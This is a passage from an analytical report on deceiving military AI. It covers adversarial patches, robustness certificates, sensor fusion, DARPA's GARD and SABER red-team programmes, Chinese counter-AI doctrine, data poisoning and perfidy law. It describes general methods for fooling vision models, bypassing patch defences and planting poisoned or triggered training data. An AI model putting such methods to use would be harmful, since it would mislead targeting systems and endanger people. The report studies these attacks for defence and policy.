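The best undefended models often have a different design or more training data. Defended models scored an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the test, than undefended models of the same or a similar design. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so developers may now be able to do better than these figures suggest.

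Some defences are weaker than their published results suggest. *Auto-ART* reports that when other researchers retested more than 50 defended models with a stronger set of attacks, most had accuracy under attack more than ten points lower than originally claimed. A defence can make the gradient hard for an attack program to follow without making the model harder to fool.

### Why one defence does not cover other attacks

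A model learns to resist only the kind of change that its developers allowed during training. The limit of 8 brightness levels allows a faint change to every part of the picture. Another common limit restricts the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and this limit is 0.5, an attacker could change one value by half its range, about 16 times as much as the first limit allows.

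A patch exceeds both limits. If a 7-by-7-pixel patch changes every colour value it covers by half the range, the total size of the change is about 6, or 12 times the second limit. A net over a truck changes far more of the picture than this patch does.

Developers can train a model on several kinds of attack at once, but *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) concludes that existing approaches bring only limited gains. Larger models and groups of models help, but require too much computing to be practical. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) notes that methods for resisting several attacks often assume developers know all of them in advance. It studies updating a model as new kinds of attack appear, which is closer to an army's situation.

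Defences against patches have a similar weakness. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 11 of them against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors. Attacks designed around a defence could substantially bypass it, though defences with complex or random elements held up better. The detector's average precision on the attacked object was also a better measure of protection than the defence's success at finding the patch. For example, a defence might locate a patch on a truck's roof and still leave the detector unable to find the truck.

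A printed patch works only over a narrow range of apparent sizes, so Zhang and colleagues at RAND suggested enlarging or shrinking each image and running a separate model at each scale, since a patch is unlikely to fool all of them. The researchers also tried shuffling the pixels in a way that would be hard for an attacker to copy. This made attacks much less effective but cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 per cent, because the network could no longer use local patterns such as edges.

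### Guarantees within a small range

Passing a test shows only that the attacks in the test failed. A *certified* model comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size, called the radius, can alter its label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change, which give such a guarantee after a single run. Suppose that no score can change by more than *K* times the size of the change to the picture, and that the top score leads the next by *m*. The label is then safe against any change smaller than

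*r* = *m* / (2*K*)

because the top score can fall by at most *Kr* while its rival rises by at most *Kr*. With *K* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the radius is 0.15.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which extends this method to models with a billion weights, uses two standard radii, 36/255 and 1. The smaller one allows a single colour value to change by 36 brightness levels. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a picture 224 pixels square, each value can change by less than a tenth of a level. A patch 20 pixels square that changes every value it covers by half the range measures about 17 on the same scale as the radii, far outside the larger one.

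Another method, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many copies of a picture with random noise added and takes the most common label. If a share *p* of the copies would receive that label, the radius is at least *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*), where *σ* is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations. With *σ* = 0.5 and 97.7 per cent agreement, the radius is at least 1. Stronger noise can increase the radius but makes objects harder to recognise, and a drone may not have time to run its model on hundreds of copies of each frame.

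A certificate guarantees that a model's label will stay the same, not that it is correct. If snow has already caused the model to label a tank as a rock, the guarantee applies to that wrong label.

### Combining sensors

A printed pattern that misleads a camera has no special effect on a radar, so Zhang and colleagues recommended sensor fusion. The benefit depends on how the system combines the sensors' reports. Suppose three sensors each miss 20 per cent of targets, independently of one another. A majority vote misses a target when at least two sensors miss it, which happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4 per cent.

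| Reports needed to declare a target | Targets missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor used alone | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.01% |

An enemy who knows how many sensors must report a target can exploit the rule. A dummy has to fool only one sensor if a single report is enough, and two if the system requires two reports, but the stricter rule makes hiding easier. If a net completely blocked the camera's view, both other sensors would have to detect the target, and the system would miss 36 per cent of targets, more than either of those sensors would miss alone. The system would do better to ignore the camera's vote if it could detect that the camera was blocked.

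Combining sensors helps much less when they fail together. Suppose thick woods hide 10 per cent of targets from all three sensors, and each sensor misses 20 per cent overall. A system that accepts any single detection then misses 10.1 per cent of targets, instead of the 0.8 per cent it would miss if the sensors failed independently. A system that requires a majority vote misses 13.1 per cent. A deceiver can also make the sensors fail together, for example with a dummy that has the right shape, a heater and a radio transmitter.

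Zhang and colleagues illustrated the problem with a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, radar and lidar. In their reading of the official investigation, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too.

The car was not taking a vote, however. Its software seems to have relied on individual sensors as their detections came in. In the 5.6 seconds before the collision, it changed its label for the pedestrian at least six times and discarded her earlier positions each time. It also treated anything it labelled "other" as stationary. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, which is ample evidence that they are crossing a road, but the software had discarded most of that evidence.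 Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and the investigators reported that this version would have avoided the collision. The crash is therefore better evidence for the value of tracking than against voting.

### Tracking and unfamiliar inputs

Zhang and colleagues recommended a tracker that keeps a list of objects and several possible explanations for each. It matches new detections to the objects' predicted positions, regardless of how the detections are labeled. If the detector labels a striped truck "truck", "bus" and "truck" in successive frames, the tracker keeps one moving object with two possible identities and can use later frames to decide between them.

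Crowding makes tracking harder. A tracker can match five detections to five objects in 120 ways, and ten to ten in more than 3.6 million, so it has to drop unlikely matches early. Dummies parked close to real vehicles make it more likely to drop the correct match.

A system can also check whether an input resembles anything in its training data. Confidence is a poor check, since softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, not on how low they are. A monitor can instead add up exp(*z*) for every raw score *z* and take the logarithm. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give 4.1, while scores of −6, −9 and −10, which produce the same confidence, give −5.9. If nearly all the training pictures gave values above zero, the system could mark a picture that gave −5.9 as unfamiliar and pass it to a person. But a monitor that wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary objects would produce 50 warnings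 for every 1,000 of them, even with no enemy nearby.

Zhang and colleagues plotted RAND's voice recordings by two statistical features. Recordings with static, lower volume or a lower sampling rate stood clearly apart from normal ones, but those with the computed disturbance were much harder to distinguish. Such a check would therefore probably catch the two most damaging changes.

The system also needs a safe response to unfamiliar conditions. DARPA's RACER programme developed software for vehicles that drive themselves off-road. *RACER's finish line* (DARPA, 2026) compares the software to a driver who slows down after noticing traffic cones and an awkwardly parked car. Slowing down reduces the risk of a crash, but an enemy could delay a supply convoy by leaving strange objects beside its route.

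### Noticing a trick and fixing it

Zhang and colleagues estimated how long each stage of the response to a new attack would take.

| Stage | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the attack | Highly variable |
| Developing a software fix or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Installing a software update | Hours |
| Training personnel | Weeks |

Developing a fix has probably become faster since 2022. Stuart Young, who managed RACER, said that retraining a model for new terrain could now take a day instead of the usual weeks. Retraining a model to counter an enemy's trick is similar work once developers have suitable pictures.

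Noticing the trick may then take up most of the time needed to counter it. Suppose new paint hides five trucks a day from a drone's software, and staff recheck a random 1 per cent of the video that the software marked as empty. They will find a hidden truck once every 20 days on average.

| Video rechecked | Average time to notice | Time to fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 days | 21 days | 41 days |
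| 1% | 20 days | 1 day | 21 days |
| 4% | 5 days | 21 days | 26 days |
| 4% | 5 days | 1 day | 6 days |

In this example, cutting the repair time from three weeks to a day halves the period in which the paint works. Shortening that period much further requires more checking. Dummies should be discovered sooner than hidden trucks, because people look at what the software flags more often than at what it doesn't.

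Disagreement between sensors can provide an earlier warning. If a camera misses 20 per cent of trucks and a radar independently finds 80 per cent, only the radar will detect 16 per cent of all trucks. If new paint makes the camera miss 60 per cent, that share rises to 48 per cent. A program could detect the change without anyone rewatching the video, and analysts could use the radar's detections to find pictures for retraining.

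Fast retraining leaves less time to check the new data. At ten seconds a picture, one person would need about 28 hours to inspect 10,000 pictures from the field. A provenance record can reduce the work by listing who collected and labelled each picture. It also includes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. If developers store the hashes securely, they can detect later changes to the files and find every model trained on a bad batch. Developers would still need to test finished models for backdoors, because the record would not expose a dishonest labeller.

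### GARD

In 2019 DARPA started the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected against specific attacks chosen in advance. GARD aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, build defences against broad classes of attack, and design more realistic tests.

The best-documented products of DARPA's GARD programme are testing tools, which DARPA (2021) described when it released them to the public. Armory is a virtual platform where researchers can test a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario and test it again. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences. DARPA's *GARD* also lists a set of pictures for studying physical patches and a collection of deliberately simple defences for researchers to practise on.

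In March 2024 Matt Turek of DARPA said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against both patches and added noise, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and requested no more money for the programme in the 2025 budget. Turek gave no figures for how well the defences worked on military systems. The benchmark of patch defences a year later found that attackers could still bypass the existing ones, so it is clearer that GARD improved testing than that it solved the problem.

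### SABER

DARPA followed GARD with SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which is building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the programme exists because attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown.

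The team is to combine physical objects, computed attacks, electronic warfare and hacking, though hacking counts only if it affects the AI. For example, an electronic attack might cut a drone's control link, forcing it to rely on software that a pattern on the ground can mislead. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, lists eight places to attack, including the scene, the sensors, their data feeds, the training database and the model itself.

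The plan has two nine-month exercises of four experiments each, the first with a self-driving ground vehicle and the second with a drone. The red team tries to reduce the vehicle's average speed in the first exercise and to make the drone's reconnaissance or strike missions fail in the second. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team will have to consider several sensors at once and will test poisoned data. The team will also work with different amounts of knowledge, from full access to guesswork, which should help show how much an attack's success depends on information that a real enemy would lack.

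Bastian's slides score the red team with the formula

*R* = 1 / (*θ*₁*P* + *θ*₂*T* + *θ*₃*C*)

For the ground vehicle, *P* is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the three weights *θ* add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal and an attack slows the vehicle from 10 to 6 metres a second, so that *P* is 0.6. With *T* at 0.5 and *C* at 0.4, the score is 2. If the team later slows the vehicle by the same amount with *T* at 0.2 and *C* at 0.1, the score rises to 3.3. The team could therefore achieve the required 20 per cent improvement by the third experiment solely by producing the attack faster and more cheaply.

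SABER will not itself improve the defences, although the red team will tell the vehicles' developers what it finds. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

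No results from the exercises appear to be public. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of preparation before the first exercise. If the schedule began with BAE's contract, the ground tests would have started around June 2026 and would run into early 2027, followed by the drone tests.

DARPA's statement about the lack of operational demonstrations is only partly out of date. The FlyTrap researchers have since fooled commercial drones in flight, and Russia has put striped trucks on roads that AI-enabled drones patrol. But FlyTrap was a controlled experiment on civilian products, and nobody has published a measurement of how the stripes affected the Hornet's software. SABER could provide such measurements for American vehicles. Outsiders may not see them, because participants need secret clearance and DARPA must approve anything they publish.

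## Counter-AI in military doctrine and organisation

Counter-AI has only some of the features of an established military specialty such as electronic warfare, which has published doctrine, permanent units, training courses, a budget and its own equipment. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has published a concept and trains with decoys, but Singer and Graham, who describe this work in detail, name no unit that specialises in it. American work is divided among research agencies, testers and ordinary brigades. SABER's red team, for example, belongs to a research programme with only two planned exercises.

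### Data, algorithms and computing power

The PLA expects AI and autonomy to dominate future battlefields and calls this "intelligent warfare", according to *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021). In February 2020 the PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily (2020), urged the armed forces to build up their own data, computing power and algorithms, and described control of data as the first contest in such a war. That May, PLA Daily warned that algorithms based on big data were still fragile when fed poisoned data.

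Counter-AI is the concept of attacking the enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. Singer and Graham trace it to a May 2025 series in PLA Daily, which argued that the most reliable way to "break intelligence" was to attack all three at once.

Attacks on data corrupt the information in the enemy's sensors and databases. For example, coatings and emitters can give a vehicle the radar, heat, visual and even engine-vibration signature of another type. The PLA could also insert false examples into the enemy's data.

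Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in the model. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists backdoors and adversarial attacks among the methods. Another idea is to disrupt a program's "reward", the score it learns to increase, so that it makes fruitless searches. A search drone trained to find as many vehicles as possible might keep returning to a field of dummies. But a drone whose weights are fixed no longer learns from rewards, so the enemy would have to exploit habits the drone had already learned, as the Go attackers did with KataGo.

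Attacks on computing power can destroy data centres and communication links, or overload them. Physical attacks have already happened in wartime, when Iranian drones struck data centres in the Gulf in 2026. Trying to overload systems by flooding the battlefield with false signals is less certain to work, because many detectors do about the same amount of calculation however many objects are present.

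Attacking all three makes it more likely that at least one attack will succeed. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of disabling a system, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent. But the attacks can also interfere with each other. Jamming a data link stops false data from reaching the enemy through it, and bombing a data centre destroys any poisoned model running there. The need to coordinate the attacks is a reason to put them under one commander.

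### The decoy guns at Zhurihe

Singer and Graham describe an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which Blue Force attacked Red Force's artillery at night and seemed to destroy it. As Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the action and announced that Blue had already lost more than half its fire units. Red had set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified these as real, and by firing at them Blue had revealed the positions of its own guns.

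Red's decoys therefore made Blue waste ammunition and expose its batteries. Gunners without AI might have fired at the same decoys, so this doesn't show that software made the mistake. Singer and Graham don't give a date, identify the units or explain what the targeting software did.

The account also seems to depend on Chinese military media. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, another PLA Daily article, notes that the newspaper's editors check that its contents agree with military and party positions. Published accounts of exercises are therefore better evidence of what the PLA wants its officers to learn than of how well a method works.

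Singer and Graham's other examples mostly concern seeing through an enemy's deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment had its pilots sort real targets from fake ones. A 2024 study looked at how underwater drones could ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship.

Chinese companies sell equipment that could be used to deceive military AI, including camouflage against several kinds of sensor, inflatable decoy radar vehicles with moving parts, and devices that generate false radar targets. Other companies sell software that tests AI models for weaknesses. Most of the physical products would also be useful against human observers, and the companies' catalogues do not show what the PLA has bought.

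Procurement records offer evidence beyond military newspapers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for tools to generate and detect deepfakes and to counteract American space systems. Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments more than large-scale purchases. The study cannot show how much counter-AI equipment the PLA has, because it omits classified purchases and items such as nets and inflatable launchers, which would not count as AI-related.

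The PLA's organisation may also be less unified than its concept. *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (The Star, November 2026) reported that brigades were experimenting with ways to counter drones, and that analysts feared duplicated effort would slow progress.

### What the Atlantic Council study found

The Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, worked with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist on Kunertova's study of how an enemy might counter NATO's AI. The study began with published sources and expert interviews. Policy specialists and scholars then tested its initial assumptions at an unclassified workshop in Washington, and the project developed scenarios for the next decade. The study collected informed opinion but did not test any AI systems.

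The experts considered four attacks most likely:

- blinding reconnaissance sensors
- spreading misinformation that algorithms cannot fit into a pattern
- cutting undersea cables
- spying on suppliers' laboratories

Kunertova claims that military AI brings no new kind of vulnerability. In the scenario she considers most plausible, which rests on this claim, careful computer security and reliable power supplies keep the risks manageable.

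But computer security cannot stop an adversarial patch, because the attacker changes the truck and not the computer. It also cannot stop an enemy from blinding a sensor or spreading misinformation, two of the four attacks on the experts' list.

The remedy also differs. Many cyber attacks exploit a mistake in a program's code or settings, which engineers can correct. When an adversarial patch fools a detector, the program has run correctly, so there is no faulty code to fix.

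Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) takes the opposite view and calls AI systems a "fundamentally new attack surface" that existing security frameworks were not designed to protect. This overstates how new some of its examples are. "Sponge" inputs, which make a model use as much computing power as possible, closely resemble older attacks that overload a web server.

Kunertova's claim is therefore wrong about adversarial examples if the comparison is with hacking, but more convincing if it is with deception, since the North Vietnamese could trigger American chemical sensors with buckets of urine. Computing a pattern from a model's gradient is new, but its military importance is still uncertain.

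### People as the weakest element

The experts ranked people as the weakest element partly for reasons that have little to do with AI. An officer who gives away a password in reply to a phishing email endangers any computer system. Trusting a wrong recommendation is more specific to AI, and Kunertova warns that officers short of time may rely more on outputs that an enemy has corrupted.

PLA writers share this concern. In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in the training data. It proposed adding deception to simulations so that officers could practise overruling bad advice. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports a later warning about models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. An enemy who found out what a commander already believed could exploit such a model,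 much as the Allies exploited German commanders' beliefs before the Normandy landings.

PLA Daily was still making the argument in December 2026, when *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) contrasted the speed of algorithms with the human ability to understand complex situations and take final responsibility. This emphasis on human ability may also reflect doubts about the PLA's own officers. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps, and officers who need that help may struggle to notice when the aids are wrong.

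Training has to measure both how often officers accept bad advice from the software and how often they reject good advice. An officer who always overrules the software will never follow its bad advice, but will lose all of its good advice too. Exercises that reward officers only for detecting deception may teach them to distrust software that is usually right.

### American deception manuals and small units

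Turner Shaw, who commands a cavalry troop in Alaska, writes in *Train to Lie* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the US Army's deception manual, FM 3-13.4, covers deception by brigades and larger forces. He says this deception is meant to mislead the enemy's commander and intelligence staff. A drone that selects its own targets has no commander on board to mislead, and it may attack a single squad.

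Shaw proposes adding two levels of deception for small units.

| Level | Example | Who may approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Military deception (existing) | A feint across a whole theatre of war | Division, corps or theatre commander |
| Tactical deception (existing) | A false brigade command post | Battalion or brigade commander |
| Small-unit deception, manoeuvre (proposed) | A simulated platoon patrol base | Company commander, who informs the battalion |
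| Small-unit deception, local (proposed) | A decoy fighting position or false heat source | Team, squad or platoon leader, who informs a superior |

He also wants platoons to carry simple kits with thermal blankets and decoy antennas, and after each exercise to record what they tried. Without these records, a useful trick may be lost when the officer who invented it moves to another unit.

Shaw's exercise in Alaska shows how a small unit can mislead a chain of sensors. His troop knew that the opposing force used radio detection to decide where to send its drones. The troop left radios transmitting in empty areas, put heated tents beside them and made false snowmobile tracks. The opposing force detected the radios and sent a drone. Its operator saw the heat and the tracks and accepted the target as real. Sometimes the opposing force then launched attack drones at an empty tent.

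This is a participant's account without success rates, and Shaw does not say that recognition software was involved. The method could still work against software that compares several sensors, because the radio, heat and tracks all supported the same false conclusion.

Small units can also interfere with each other's deceptions. In another exercise, Shaw's brigade set up a false command post and gave misleading names to the Wi-Fi devices at the real one. A team looking for the brigade found the false post and prepared to jam it. Shaw warns that a company commander who renamed a device "Brigade Main" without asking could draw attention to a real headquarters the brigade was trying to hide.

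American programmes that deal directly with AI mostly protect the country's own models. Singer and Graham list GARD, IARPA's search for backdoors, NIST's guidance on managing AI risks, and the Pentagon test office's guidance on continuous testing. Singer and Graham advise giving the forces that play the enemy in exercises AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception equipment, and using both real and fake targets in every major exercise. That would connect work on software with the field deception Shaw describes.

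### Other armed forces

Units in Ukraine have developed deception through practice, as Maurin's did with its false radio call. Shaw cites reports that Russian forces imitate drone control stations and make large numbers of false drones appear on enemy systems. These examples show what troops do, but not which organisation in either army is responsible for counter-AI.

The Australian debate is more explicit. An essay in The Forge argues that Australia cannot match larger powers' spending on AI and should specialise in defeating their systems. It proposes "Data Deserts" and "Inverse Logic", two concepts for exploiting AI's dependence on data and on predictable behaviour. The Runway, an Australian air force learning site, also teaches that an enemy may manipulate training data. Neither source assigns counter-AI work to a unit, though both can influence doctrine.

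The essay exaggerates how far American spending on AI exceeds Australia's. It says the United States spent about $875 billion on AI in 2022, but its own table puts total American defence spending that year at $767 billion and annual pledges for military AI research at $0.8 billion to $2.5 billion. Those pledges are roughly 16 to 50 times the Australian fund used for comparison, which provides $0.5 billion over ten years, or $50 million a year. For Britain the table gives an estimate of $0.4 billion to $0.5 billion, because the defence ministry had made no public pledge. None of these figures separates counter-AI from other work on AI.

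*A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* (2026), an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, urges the navy to develop its own counter-AI methods. It argues that Chinese AI can locate Taiwan's hidden forces by filling gaps in an incomplete picture of the battlefield. It proposes polluting the data and using tactical deception, which would turn the PLA's own concept against it.

### Who should do the work

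One view is that counter-AI belongs with electronic warfare and deception units, which already have transmitters, dummies and knowledge of enemy sensors. Kunertova says Western forces neglect electronic warfare and often treat it as secondary to cyber operations or keep the two apart. Workshop participants considering a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region tended to choose electronic warfare and diplomacy first. But jamming works poorly against a drone that needs no radio link, and deception units may not know how the drone's software responds to a new camouflage net or pattern.

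Data and software teams are better placed to find that out because they can test disguises on a captured drone, compute patterns and retrain their own side's models. NDU Press (2026) describes a growing military competition to "degrade and defeat adversary analytics" that is less familiar to soldiers than other kinds. However, a software team cannot put nets on a thousand trucks or see how the nets hold up in mud and rain.

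A third possibility is to give the job to the intelligence services. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should poison enemy training data through covert action under Title 50 of the US Code. Intelligence services are more likely to have access to a foreign supplier months before a war. But if the attack depends on a trigger, such as a mark on a vehicle's roof, the intelligence service has to tell the army what to paint, and the secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it.

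Counter-AI work divides more naturally by task than by service. A small central team could study captured systems and test possible disguises, while field units use the disguises and report the results. Brigades should still have some freedom to experiment, even if they duplicate effort, because it is harder for the enemy to retrain its models against many different paint schemes than against one.

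Approval for a disguise should depend on the harm if the enemy discovered it, as well as on the size of the unit. Under Shaw's proposal, a squad leader could probably approve a disguise for a single vehicle because its effect would be local. That is reasonable for a tarpaulin or a heater. But if the disguise is a pattern computed from a captured model, one photograph could let the enemy retrain its drones and make the pattern useless along the whole front.

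## Deceiving machines under the law of armed conflict

Most deception in war is lawful. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which is deception that abuses the protection the law gives to civilians, medical staff, the wounded and people who surrender.

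To break this rule, a deceiver must lead an enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection or obliges him to give it. The deceiver must intend to betray that confidence, and the deception must result in death, injury or capture. Soldiers who raise a white flag and then shoot the troops who come to accept their surrender meet every element. Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, contrasts this with a force that sends out a few men under a flag of truce only to gain time. This does not break the perfidy rule, because nobody is killed, injured or captured, but it is still illegal. Article 38 bans improper use of the flag of truce, the red cross and similar emblems whatever the result.

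Damage to property does not count as perfidy, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*. A truck crew that tricked an uncrewed drone into ignoring the truck and then shot the drone down would not break the perfidy rule.

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The treaty therefore did not bind the United States, Israel or Iran in their 2026 war, or either side in the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan.

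Customary law, which consists of general practices that states accept as binding, fills much of this gap. It also prohibits perfidy, in civil wars as well as wars between states. States disagree about whether it forbids capturing an enemy by perfidy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that it does, while the United States recognizes only a ban on killing and wounding. The Hague Regulations of 1907 also remain in force and forbid killing or wounding "treacherously", a broader but vaguer term.

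### Five deceptions

| Deception | Protection it falsely claims | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A patch makes a tank unrecognisable | None | Lawful ruse |
| A patch makes the tank read as a civilian bus | Civilian status | Probably lawful for hiding, disputed if the crew uses it to kill |
| A patch makes the tank read as an ambulance | Medical status | Same dispute, and possible misuse of an emblem |
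| A decoy draws fire towards a village | None | Not perfidy, but the deceiver has duties to the villagers |
| A false signal makes a weapon strike civilians | None | Not perfidy, but an unlawful attack if deliberate |

A tank that the software cannot recognise is camouflaged. The crew are not claiming legal protection by using camouflage, so they may fire on the enemy while using it.

An attacker can also compute a patch to produce a particular wrong label, such as "bus". This does claim protection, and Article 37 lists feigning civilian status as an example of perfidy. But a tank crew that used the patch only to drive past a drone would cause no death, injury or capture. Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese reach a similar conclusion in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) about disguising a military computer network as a civilian one purely for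 defence, which they compare to camouflage. If the crew used the false label to get close to enemy soldiers and kill them, the remaining questions would be what the crew intended and whether it had betrayed anyone's confidence.

Intent may be hard to prove because the side using a patch usually cannot see what label the enemy's software assigns to its tank. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (International Review of the Red Cross), distinguishes a patch designed to produce a protected label from one that merely stops the software from reporting a soldier or tank. The second kind might produce the label "medic" without its makers knowing. An army that tested its patch on a captured drone could read the label and could not claim ignorance, which gives armies a reason not to check.

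The ambulance patch raises the same questions and also involves the ban on misusing emblems. Kwik and Wiese argue that this ban is absolute, so it applies whether the misuse deceives a person or a machine. But a pattern that only software classifies as a red cross may not legally be an emblem. Price suggests extending the emblem rule to images meant to look like a red cross to a machine, which implies that the present rule may not cover them. Legal experts have disagreed about whether sending email from a false ICRC address counts as misuse. The case would be clearer if the tank imitated a recognised radio signal for medical vehicles, because Article 38 also covers signals that the treaties provide for.

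The ICRC is testing a digital emblem backed by cryptographic certificates, which would be much harder to imitate. It could help a weapon recognise genuine medical sites and vehicles, but the law would still protect an ambulance without a certificate. A weapon that spared only vehicles with certificates would therefore endanger real ambulances that lacked them.

A military force can also invent protected people instead of disguising its soldiers. A false input could make the enemy's surveillance system report dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound, so that the enemy cancels a strike. Kwik is initially inclined to think this is not the crime of using human shields, because no real civilian is in danger, but accepts that lawyers could argue either way.

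### Whether a machine can be betrayed

Lawyers disagreed about whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy before they applied the question to recognition software. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, considers an attacker who kills an enemy officer by sending harmful software to the officer's pacemaker, disguised as an update from the manufacturer. The pacemaker accepts it automatically, so no person is deceived. Most of the manual's experts considered this perfidy, while a minority held that only a human can have the confidence that perfidy betrays.

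Price defends the minority view. Article 37 refers to an adversary who can be killed, injured or captured, which describes people, not equipment. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime and American military commission law both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Price adds that a pacemaker accepts any update file that meets its programmed conditions and holds no belief about whether the sender is a civilian.

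Price acknowledges that this view produces an awkward result. If the officer has to approve the update on a phone, the attacker has deceived a person and may have committed perfidy, but if the software installs itself, the attacker has not committed perfidy, even though the officer dies in the same way. Price answers that the rule exists to preserve trust between people, so that enemies can still negotiate, surrender and spare civilians, and not to help armies trust their computers. The law likewise allows an army to use its enemy's passwords, because each side is responsible for guarding its own.

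Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, discusses a weapon programmed to hold fire when it detects a white flag, and an enemy who raises the flag and then attacks. Velenczei similarly concludes that under current understandings an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived in the legal sense is "highly limited, if not impossible". Deception is easier to establish if a person operates the weapon remotely, because the flag then deceives the operator. Kwik (2024) also preferred the reading that requires a human to be deceived.

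Both have since supported the opposite view. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Kwik and Velenczei describe a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that transmits humanitarian identification codes. The enemy's AI classifies the convoy as medical, so another system withholds fire. The convoy then launches drones that kill the defenders. The three lawyers argue that this is already perfidy under Article 37. In their view, the enemy system relied on the signal in a "functional" sense, because the system gave the convoy the protection the law requires for a real medical convoy.

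Their main argument is that if the law allowed armies to deceive weapons by imitating ambulances, their enemies would have a reason to make weapons that ignore signs of protection. The more reliably a weapon spares ambulances, the easier it is to exploit in this way. Price foresaw the same danger but would address it by extending the emblem rule. That could work for ambulances but not for buses, because civilians have no emblem.

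A middle position holds that the enemy betrays the trust of the weapon's designers and operators. A designer who programs a weapon to hold fire for a white flag expects the enemy to use the flag honestly. An enemy who abuses the flag betrays that expectation, even if nobody is watching at the time. Kwik mentions a related possibility, that the weapon is an extension of its owner's will, so the owner is the one deceived. But Article 37 also requires the deceiver to lead an adversary to believe something about protection, and the designer may never have formed any belief about this particular vehicle.

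The human reading fits the wording better and is the safer basis for a criminal conviction. The functional reading better serves the purpose of protecting people who cannot defend themselves, but it needs a clear limit. Malicious software nearly always imitates civilian software, and Price warns that states would ignore a rule against such disguises. White and colleagues partly answer this by limiting the prohibition to deliberate imitation of a protected status that leads to human casualties.

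The dispute matters less for many current weapons because a person approves the strike. If an operator sees only the word "ambulance" on a map and cancels the strike, the patch has deceived a human. An operator who watches the video and sees a tank can still order the strike, because the patch has deceived only the software.

### When a countermeasure is itself an attack

The decoy near the village and the false signal are not perfidy, because neither involves a claim to protected status. The deceiver has stricter duties, however, if they have launched an attack. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

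A printed pattern, like computer code, is not violent in itself. Many lawyers now call a cyber operation an attack if violence is its foreseeable result. Kwik applies this test to deception of AI and sorts cases by what the deceiver wants to achieve.

| What the deceiver wants | Is it an attack, in Kwik's view? |
|---|---|
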